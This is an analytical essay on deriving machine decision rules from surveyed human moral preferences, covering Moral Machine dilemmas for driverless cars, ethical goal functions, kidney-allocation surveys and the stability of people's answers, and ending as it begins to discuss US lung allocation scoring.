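SEED-SET uses a language model partly because few records exist of what people find fair. Driverless cars are an exception, because since 2016 millions of people have told researchers whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Researchers have fitted utilities to answers like these so that a car could score dilemmas nobody has judged.

### The Moral Machine

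Most of the answers come from the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. Each screen shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. The characters include babies, elderly people, doctors, athletes, criminals and pets.

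A session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other 12 test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. The software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each visitor sees a tiny fraction of the roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, but the random variation lets an analyst use all visitors' answers to separate the effect of each factor.

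*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and expressed each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young about three times in four when a dilemma set young against old. The preferences for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and young over old were the strongest. Those for women, for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Strength also varied by region, with the preference for the young much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America.

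Visitors chose to take part, so the sample does not represent any country's population. Millions of answers leave almost no random error, but they do not correct for this self-selection. Awad and colleagues accept this limitation and warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They think the sample is close to the tech-savvy public that will buy driverless cars first. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites Etienne's argument that the Moral Machine does not represent society's general view.

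### A vote among models

Percentages like these don't determine what a car should do when the factors conflict, such as when it must choose between two elderly passengers and a teenager who is crossing illegally. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that can decide any such dilemma. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, whom they call voters.

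The team described each outcome with 23 numbers: a count for each of 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter then got a separate set of weights, *β*. The chance that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

P = Φ( *β* · (*x* − *z*) )

which is the probit model again, with *β* · (*x* − *z*) as the gap between the two weighted sums. Suppose a voter's weights are 0.6 for each child spared, 0.3 for each adult and −0.4 if the group is crossing illegally. Sparing one child who is crossing illegally scores 0.2, and sparing two adults who are crossing legally scores 0.6. The gap of 0.4 gives a 66 per cent chance that this voter spares the adults.

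A car with a split second to act cannot consult 1.3 million models, so the team averaged their weights in advance to get one summary model. The car can then compute each option's utility in this model and choose the highest, without holding a vote among the preferences the model generates. A theorem in the paper justifies skipping the vote. If *x* has a higher utility than *z* in the summary model, every ranking with *x* above *z* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The option with the highest utility is therefore a winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

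The choice of voting rule stops mattering because averaging has already removed the disagreement, replacing 1.3 million people with copies of one typical voter whose answers vary at random. Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their fitted utility gaps are larger. Suppose two voters favour the pedestrians by a gap of 1 and a third favours the passengers by a gap of 3. The average favours the passengers by a gap of one third, but if the three voters' models were kept separate, the pedestrians would get 56 per cent of the expected vote.

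Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, the summary model gave the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time, and with ten options 95.1 per cent of the time. These figures do not measure how well the individual models predict real people. That step is less reliable, because voters answered about 14 questions each on average, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 attributes and artificial voters whose true weights were known, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons 88.2 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from one common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's model.

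Averaging everyone's answers together also lets large groups outweigh small ones in every decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) therefore fits a separate model to each country's Moral Machine answers and uses proportional voting rules to combine the models' choices.

### The Ethical Goal Function

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, asked far fewer people more detailed questions. They ran a *discrete choice experiment*, a survey in which people choose between options described by their attributes and the analyst infers the weight of each attribute from those choices. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus through posters and announcements, and excluded two after attention and consistency checks. Four in five participants were aged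 18 to 24.

Each participant answered 24 questions from a pool of 30. Each question described in words two actions the car could take and included a "no choice" option, in which the car takes no action. The descriptions covered six attributes with four levels each: physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm.

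The resulting formula, which the team calls an Ethical Goal Function, has two stages. The first sorts outcomes into a low-harm group (no harm or minor injury) and a high-harm group (severe injury or death). If the two options fall into different groups, the car takes the low-harm option. If they fall into the same group, the second stage adds up each option's logit weights for all six attributes, and the car takes the option with the higher total. This stage uses one set of weights for "critical" choices between high-harm outcomes and another for "non-critical" choices between low-harm ones.

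A banded ordering like the first stage would have removed the cycles from SEED-SET's grid prompt. The main experiment could not test this stage because no question mixed the two harm groups. The researchers left out such questions because they expected people to avoid the worse harm whatever else was at stake, which would have hidden the effect of the other attributes. They based the first-stage rule on the behaviour of the ten participants in their pilot study.

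The researchers print a sample question that shows how the second stage works. Both options involve a minor injury and low distress, so they differ in only four attributes.

| Attribute | Option 1 | Weight | Option 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's responsibility | Victim of outside factors | −0.91 | None | −0.72 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over | −0.48 | 20–49 | −0.63 |
| Legality | Minor infraction | −0.58 | Severe violation | −0.99 |
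| Environmental harm | High | −1.00 | Minimal | −0.34 |
| Total | | −2.97 | | −2.68 |

Option 2's utility is higher by 0.29. Leaving aside a small constant for the order of the options, the model predicts that 57 per cent of people would choose it. A car that follows the formula would choose it every time, even though the prediction is only for a narrow majority among students. Environmental harm determines the result here, but 23 per cent of the participants said a car should never take it into account.

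### A legal death or an illegal injury

The critical weights lead to a much stranger result. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* lists them in full.

| Attribute | Weights in critical scenarios |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury +0.45, death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full 0.00, partial −1.40, none −1.89, victim of outside factors −1.47 |
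| Victim's age | 80 or over 0.00, 50–70 −0.33, 20–49 −1.77, child −1.30 |
| Legality | Fully legal 0.00, minor infraction −1.71, moderate −1.24, severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0.00, low +0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

Every critical option involved either a severe injury or a death, so only the gap between their two weights has meaning. The positive weight on severe injury therefore does not mean that participants liked it. Before rounding, the weights are +0.455 for severe injury and −0.697 for death, a gap of 1.15. When two outcomes are otherwise identical, the model predicts that about 76 per cent of people would choose the injury and 24 per cent the death.

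Now suppose the car can either kill a pedestrian while driving legally or severely injure the same pedestrian while breaking a traffic rule.

| Outcome | Harm | Legality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, fully legal | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Severe injury, minor infraction | +0.45 | −1.71 | −1.26 |
| Severe injury, moderate infraction | +0.45 | −1.24 | −0.79 |
| Severe injury, severe violation | +0.45 | −1.87 | −1.42 |

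The death gets the highest score in every comparison, though its lead over the moderate infraction is too small to mean much. The questionnaire's example of a minor infraction was briefly crossing into a bus lane to avoid an obstacle. A car that applied these weights literally would kill a pedestrian rather than enter a bus lane and injure one.

The participants probably didn't want this. All of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account, but only 13 per cent said the same of legality, and 21 per cent said that legality should never count. Part of the explanation may be the violations used to represent legality. The severe ones included running a red light and driving on the wrong side of the road, which endanger people not mentioned in the description. Participants who rejected those options may have been trying to prevent further deaths, but that cannot explain the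 bus lane result.

The design explains more, because the critical model has to estimate 14 differences between attribute levels from only 12 critical questions. There is one difference each for physical and psychological harm and three for each of the other four attributes. In this model, the split between the two actions in each question supplies one equation, and 12 equations cannot determine 14 unknowns. The only other information comes from "no choice" answers, which made up 3.4 per cent of responses across the whole experiment. The data therefore leave considerable uncertainty about how to divide blame among the attributes. If the illegal options also tended to have younger or more innocent victims, for example, the legality weights could reflect some of the objection to harming those victims.

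Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs of weights in the critical model with correlations above 0.8 in magnitude, including 0.93 between the weights for moderate and severe violations. They take this as a sign that participants mentally group legal violations together. But these are correlations between estimates, so if the model has overestimated one penalty, it has probably overestimated the other too. This makes the step from legal to illegal driving less certain than the differences between violations. The table also gives fully legal driving a standard error of 0.41. A true baseline would be fixed at zero with no error, so the *p*-values beside the penalties understate the uncertainty about their size.

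The order of some weights is another reason for caution. A minor infraction carries a larger penalty than a moderate one, a victim aged 20 to 49 is weighted more heavily than a child, and low environmental damage scores better than minimal damage. In the non-critical model, which was based on 18 questions, the penalties for illegality rise in the expected order.

The researchers could check the bus-lane result against the raw answers if any critical question asked people to choose between a death with no traffic offence and an injury with one. A designer could also prevent that result by giving death its own harm group. The car would then never accept a death to avoid a traffic offence, but it would accept any number of severe injuries to avoid one death, unless the formula included the number of victims, which it currently does not.

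### How good is 63.8 per cent?

To test the model, Gros and colleagues split the answers into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. On average, the predictions were right for 63.8 per cent of the choices between the two actions. The team compares this with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

A more demanding baseline is a lookup table that lists the more popular action for each of the 30 questions. Its accuracy depends on how much people agreed. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.29. If people chose the two actions about equally often overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that two people who answered the same question disagreed about 35 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. That rate could come from a split of about 77 to 23 on every question, and the table would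 then be right about 77 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, people could be unanimous on 29 per cent of the questions and evenly divided on the rest, and the table would be right about 65 per cent of the time. The formula's accuracy, 63.8 per cent, is slightly below the lower figure.

The same calculation makes the formula's score less disappointing in one way, because when people disagree this much, no rule that gives everyone the same answer could score above about 77 per cent. The researchers reasonably regard much of the disagreement as a real difference in values.

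A lookup table gives no prediction for a question outside its data, and a formula is supposed to help with those questions. The test did not examine whether it does. The five parts contained 417 or 418 answers each, which suggests that the researchers divided individual answers rather than whole questions. Almost every question in a test part would then also have appeared in the data used for fitting. Holding out whole questions would be a better test for a car that will meet new situations.

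The 63.8 per cent figure also comes from a simplified model. Because of the correlations, the team removed or merged several levels before the test, including the moderate infraction, and cut the critical model from 23 parameters to about 14. The published weights, including those behind the bus-lane result, come from the larger version.

The team also reports a McFadden's rho-squared, a measure of fit, of 0.43 for the critical model and calls it strong. This compares the model with a baseline that treats the two actions and "no choice" as equally likely. Overall, people picked "no choice" in 3.4 per cent of questions. If the rate was the same in the critical questions, using a baseline that accounts for it lowers the statistic to about 0.23.

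### Equal treatment as the missing answer

Both formulas rest on questions that make people choose between victims, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this matters with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to say which group a car should save, while the others could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

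In a further study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road. One made decisions using only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also considered people's age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent of respondents. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. The pooled answers might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

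In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two options said whom the car would "kill", while the equal option did not mention killing. They argued that the equal option could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in another study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though it was still 92.6 per cent for gender.

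The reply also presents unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who set a slider for each factor after finishing their dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Visitors still favoured larger groups, the young, humans and people crossing legally. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, staying on course and social status. In the dilemmas, however, the same visitors had favoured high-status characters, and the team concedes that this discrepancy matters.

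The two sides agree on status and nearly agree on gender, but not on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider responses clearly favoured the young. Each method pushes people towards the result it produced. The survey's wording made equality attractive, and the sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier forced choices.

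Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that the preference for the young would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly all visitors had ignored age. A gap of 49 percentage points could arise if 49 per cent of visitors always saved the young and the other 51 per cent ignored age.

The "no choice" option in the Dutch experiment meant that the car would do nothing, not that it would ignore the victim's age, so it does not solve the problem. Equal treatment is also an incomplete instruction, because the car still needs a way to choose its path. A designer who accepts Bigman and Gray's results can give personal features a weight of zero and have the car decide by the remaining attributes, or by lottery when those are equal.

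### Popular preferences and ethical rules

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already published guidelines that Awad and colleagues describe as the first official attempt to guide the ethical choices of driverless cars. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the Moral Machine's results. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

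Rule 9 would remove the victim's age from the Dutch formula, and gender, age, fitness and profession from the voting system. If a designer leaves age out and refits the model, the weights of attributes that often accompanied young victims in the questionnaire will include part of the effect of age. It is safer to fit the model with age included and then set its weight to zero, if the questionnaire varied the attributes independently enough to separate their effects.

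The German commission reached its rule without a survey, and some philosophers think no survey could have justified one. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that deriving a car's ethics from people's preferences commits the naturalistic fallacy, the error of inferring what ought to happen purely from facts about what does happen. Dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect human preferences would make the inference valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery.

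Kim and colleagues apply the argument to the Moral Machine. If a culture undervalued a minority, cars built on an accurate model of its preferences would carry the same prejudice. Leaving race out of the dilemmas, as the designers did, doesn't remove the problem, because the omission is itself an ethical choice and the preferences they did include have received no such scrutiny. Kim and colleagues also argue that the designers can't appeal to utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most happiness or some other intrinsic good. A fitted utility measures only what people prefer, and they may prefer it out of prejudice.

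Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting on practical grounds. Philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, but a car whose brakes fail still needs a way to choose between outcomes. They would use the vote only when technical ways of avoiding the crash and legal constraints have failed to settle the matter, and they hope to add ethical principles over time. They also cite an argument that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. It can do so when the mistakes differ from person to person, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

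The philosophers' objection identifies a missing premise, which is that a car should do what most people prefer when established principles don't settle the matter. That is a claim about democratic legitimacy, and its defenders have to argue for it. Survey data can still be useful, even in Kim and colleagues' own proposal. There, ethical principles state the conditions that an action must meet, such as respect for the autonomy of everyone affected, and data on people's beliefs and values help to establish whether the action meets them.

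*Goodness behind a wheel* describes another option, "hybrid" methods that combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. These methods can expose a popular prejudice, but Kim and colleagues point out that professional ethicists disagree too, and that nobody can check the ethicists' intuitions without already having a valid principle to compare them with.

Awad and colleagues make a more modest claim for their Moral Machine data. They say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should know that they will face a backlash if they give children no priority and a car then kills a child. A survey is the right tool for this warning, because the warning is about what the public will accept.

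### Words, pictures and probabilities

The weights depend on how researchers put the question, even when they are treated only as a record of what people accept. The Moral Machine used drawings with optional text, and the Dutch experiment used text alone. Gros and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, in which people gave different moral answers to written descriptions, schematic drawings and 3D animations. The more immersive formats often made people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to choose whatever did the least total harm.

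The researchers chose text because it was the clearest way to present six attributes at once, and most participants found the scenarios understandable. Some wanted more than text, and one said they would be more confident "if I could see the situation". No format is neutral. An animation conveys speed and danger better than a table, but it also adds details, such as a victim's face, that a designer may want people to ignore. A designer could run the same choices in two formats and keep only the weights that stay about the same in both.

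Answers also change with the role people imagine for themselves. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* warns that what people want from their own car is likely to be more self-serving than what they recommend for cars in general. If visitors answer as citizens, the resulting weight for passengers' lives may therefore be lower than the same people would want as buyers.

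Neither experiment asked about risk. In the Moral Machine, every character's age and fate were certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. A real car might have to choose between braking, which has a 5 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian and otherwise does no harm, and swerving, which is certain to cause a minor injury. The Ethical Goal Function has no score for braking, because the possible outcomes fall into both harm groups, whose weights do not share a scale. The designer would have to decide how large a chance of death makes a situation "critical", and none of the experiment's 2,088 answers helps to set that threshold. If it is 10 per cent, the car treats both options as low-harm and may brake, but if it is 1 per cent, the car must swerve.

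## Kidney surveys that ask the same question ten times

A fitted utility is only as reliable as the answers used to fit it. If someone would spare the pedestrians on Monday and the passengers on Thursday, the weights depend on which day the researcher asked. Much of the evidence on how often people switch comes from surveys on kidney allocation by researchers at Duke University and their collaborators. They ask people which of two patients should get a scarce kidney, and want an algorithm to use the weights learned from the answers.

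### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Someone who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade, with each donor giving to the patient in the next pair around a loop. The loops are short because surgeons perform all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A program searches for the best set of loops, using priority weights that a committee has often set ad hoc.

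In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues took the weights from a survey instead. They first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age had 80 mentions in favour of considering it and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next, well ahead of having dependents (18 to 5). The team kept the top three attributes and gave each two levels, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each kind of patient.

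| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
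| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A program that added up these scores would save one patient of the first kind rather than four of the second, since 4 × 0.236 is 0.944. But the scores record how reliably people chose one patient over another, and nobody in the survey had to choose between different numbers of patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the matching of that size with the highest total score.

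In 20 simulations of five years each, the adapted program and a standard one both matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard program matched all eight kinds of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so a low score did most harm to patients who were already at a disadvantage.

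The exact scores hardly mattered in the simulations. When the team replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 1.000 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, the program matched nearly the same proportions of each kind of patient. One top and one bottom patient together score more than two of the second kind under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but less under the new weights (1.993 against 1.998). Such choices evidently made little difference. This is reassuring for tie-breaking, but it wouldn't carry over to a program that matched fewer patients to favor higher-scoring ones. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange.

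### The same six pairs, for two weeks

Each of those 289 people judged each pair once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The team shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the attributes to make these pairs harder to recognise. They dropped anyone who gave fewer than 300 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

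They defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of times the person picked their more common answer. The lowest possible value is 50 per cent, but someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59 per cent, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

| Pair in the second study | Split of all answers | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | More than 99 to 1 | 99.0 to 99.6% |
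| Controversial pair 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

The first study described patients with four attributes instead of five, and participants' answers were more stable. Only one of its pairs really divided people, and stability on that pair was 89.7 per cent. In the second study, 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

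Even with an average stability of 86 per cent, a survey that asks a question only once may miss a person's usual answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time has a 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 per cent, chance of giving different answers on two random occasions. The average chance across the participants is nearer 20 per cent, because some people switched much more than others. For example, two people with stabilities of 100 and 72 per cent also average 86 per cent, but their chances of giving two different answers are 0 and about 40 per cent, which average about 20 per cent.

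### Close calls, not haste

The response times don't support carelessness as the reason people changed their answers. In the second study, average stability was 93.1 per cent over all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1 per cent over those that took at least nine seconds. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the most evenly divided pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the switching either, since the patients in one pair differed in all five attributes and stability was still 99 per cent.

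Stability did vary with how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' total scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with smaller gaps were less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability. This correlation is partly circular, because the fit included the answers to the repeated pairs, and a participant who kept switching would pull their own gap towards zero.

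In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided that overlap by fitting the weights to the other pairs only, and still found that participants switched answers more often when the choice was closer. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They report that participants changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

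Boerstler and colleagues also looked beyond the six repeated pairs by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study. For two sessions with the same person, about 80 per cent of the predictions matched. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so even an invented participant who applied a fixed list of rules without error reached only 88 or 89 per cent, which is a better benchmark than 100 per cent.

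Models of different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of predictions, only slightly less than models of the same person from different sessions. This small difference probably understates how much more people resemble their earlier selves than they resemble strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less estimation error than the single-session models.

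### Noise, a changing view or no settled view

Boerstler and colleagues take the drop from 88 to 80 per cent as evidence that participants changed how they decided. It isn't strong evidence, because a person with a fixed view who sometimes made mistakes would also do worse than an invented participant who never made any.

The time between sessions is more informative. If people have fixed views but sometimes slip, their answers should conflict as often a week apart as a day apart, whereas if their views drift, conflicts should become more common over time. In the follow-up, models from more distant sessions agreed less, but the correlation was only −0.12, which suggests that drift is real but small. The follow-up and Boerstler's second study also repeated pairs within a session, which allows a sharper test. If people contradict themselves as often within 20 minutes as across a week, drift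 can't be the main cause of the contradictions.

Keswani and colleagues think people's answers change for different reasons. They split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were. Those with stable answers tended to rely more and more on their most important attribute. A group of 55 gave unstable answers but used many attributes in much the same way throughout, which looks like noise. Another 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weights fitted to their answers kept shifting. A median split labels about half the participants unstable regardless of how stable they are overall, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. People who come to rely on one attribute may be tired, or they may have worked out what they care about, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

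The three explanations affect a fitted utility differently. Logit models assume noise around a fixed view, so under that explanation more answers will bring the weights closer to that view, although the size of the gaps will still depend on the amount of noise.

If a person's view changes between sessions, pooling the sessions can produce weights that the person never held. Someone who decides by waiting time in the first week and by dependents in the second will appear to have given some weight to both throughout. The designer then has to choose which week's answers to use. The later answers are the better guide if the person has been thinking about the question, and the earlier ones are better if the person has got bored.

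When a respondent has no settled view, the model returns a gap near zero between the two patients' scores, as it does for someone who is certain that their claims are equal. A program that always picks the higher score will then decide who gets the kidney based on a meaningless difference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the outcome even though the person answering may not. A lottery or a committee decision would suit such answers better.

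### Choosing the next question

Surveys are expensive, so many researchers use active learning to choose the questions, as SEED-SET does with its comparisons. The most informative questions tend to be close calls, which are also the ones people answer least consistently.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested the consequences on simulated people whose true preferences they knew. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons. The team compared two adaptive methods of choosing the questions with random selection. One method chose the pair nearest to the point where the person's estimated preference switched from one option to the other. The second, a Bayesian method, chose the pair whose answer was expected to provide the most information.

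The Bayesian method worked well despite slips in the final choice. Even with a lot of this noise, it did better than randomly chosen questions after about 20 comparisons. But it usually had no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

Adaptive methods could suffer more when the simulated person's preferences changed partway through the survey. When there were five attributes and the person switched to deciding by only one after ten questions, the Bayesian method was beating random questions again within about ten more. With ten attributes and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because the outdated answers still affected which questions were chosen. Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when the simulated person decided by if-then rules but the software fitted a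 weighted sum.

The choice of method therefore depends on why people switch, which a designer is unlikely to know in advance. Including some random and repeated questions in an adaptive survey would make the survey slightly less efficient but give the designer a chance to find out.

### What people say they are doing

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and why. Two of the pairs of patients they discussed came from Boerstler's study, where many people had changed their answers when asked again. Most models in this field are additive, so each attribute adds points regardless of the others, usually in proportion to its size. The interviewees often reasoned differently.

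Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise valued attributes nonlinearly. One described having dependents "as more binary", so that a first child counted and a second added nothing. A weighted sum fitted to that person's choices would count the first child too little and the second too much. For two others, dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Some people counted points for each patient, which is close to an additive model, but when the interviewers asked about weights, people could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

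Another interviewee put years of life gained first and would consider dependents "only if the first factor is close". Like the threshold in SEED-SET's grid prompt, this rule can produce circular preferences, so a fitted model might treat some answers as mistakes even if the person followed the rule perfectly.

Four interviewees changed their minds while explaining themselves. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Explanations also don't always match choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with the most stable answers rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected. The interviews are good evidence about the reasons people accept, but weaker evidence about the rule that produces their choices.

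Additive models can do well on simple choices. Freedman and colleagues fitted one in which each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, roughly 0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. It ranks the eight kinds of patient in the same order as the separate scores. (The published table appears to attach some of these scores to the wrong patients, since the printed scores don't multiply correctly.) But the survey used only two levels per attribute, so it could not detect thresholds.

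*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes richer descriptions of how people decide, using models with two stages. The first stage learns how a person edits each attribute, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none", and the second uses a fixed rule, such as Bradley-Terry, to combine the edited values. These models predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier ones, and people can read the rules they contain. However, the first stage edits each patient's attributes separately, so a model with Bradley-Terry in the second stage can represent "any dependents or none" but not "ignore a gap of two years", which depends on both patients.

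### Do the errors cancel in a crowd?

For a designer who wants one set of weights for a whole population, individual inconsistency matters little if it comes from random slips that are equally common on both sides, because these mostly average out. If 60 per cent of people favour patient A and everyone gives the opposite of their preferred answer 14 per cent of the time, A still gets a majority, though it falls to about 57 per cent.

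A majority preference may lose if the people who hold it are less sure than the minority. Suppose 55 per cent of people lean towards A but choose B 20 per cent of the time, while the other 45 per cent favour B and choose A only 5 per cent of the time. A then gets 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46 per cent of the answers, and loses. Whether that is wrong depends on whether a firm view should count for more than a hesitant one. Errors also don't cancel out when everyone drifts the same way, as when they all grow tired and fall back on the same attribute.

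Boerstler and colleagues make a similar point about their most evenly divided pair, where one patient received 52.9 per cent of the answers. They argue that because participants sometimes switched their answers, it is hard to be certain that this patient is really the popular choice. But with only 52 participants, the margin of error on that figure is at least five percentage points, so the lead would be uncertain even if nobody had switched.

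There is little direct evidence on averaging. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) compared models of individuals with a single model of the whole group, using what appear to be the same two-week data. With their main algorithm, the individual models were 91.9 per cent accurate in the first data set and the group model 91.5 per cent. In the second, the group model was slightly ahead, at 90.9 against 89.9 per cent. Adding information about each participant's stability to the group model changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

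These results seem to favour pooling, but the researchers also gave the models details such as the participant's location and response time, which could help a group model tell people apart. In the follow-up with 404 participants, by contrast, a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals worse than their own models did, whether or not their answers were stable, though it was also a different type of model.

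Both comparisons measure how well a pooled model predicts individuals. A population's weights could be steady from week to week and still predict individuals badly, because people disagree with one another. To find out whether the errors cancel, researchers would have to fit one set of weights to everyone's first session and another to everyone's last, then check whether the two rank the patients in the same order.

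## The US organ allocation score built from community priorities

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their survey weights in a real kidney exchange. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for allocating deceased donors' organs, has however used a weighted score to rank lung candidates since March 2023. It developed the score after asking surgeons, patients and others in the transplant community which considerations should count for more.

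### One score instead of 36 classes

Before the change, software sorted the candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 ranked classes by distance, age and blood type. Medical need affected the order only within a class. In an example from *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021), a severely ill candidate with a medical priority score of 90 out of 100, whose hospital was 251 nautical miles from the donor, ranked below a candidate with a score of 30 whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles.

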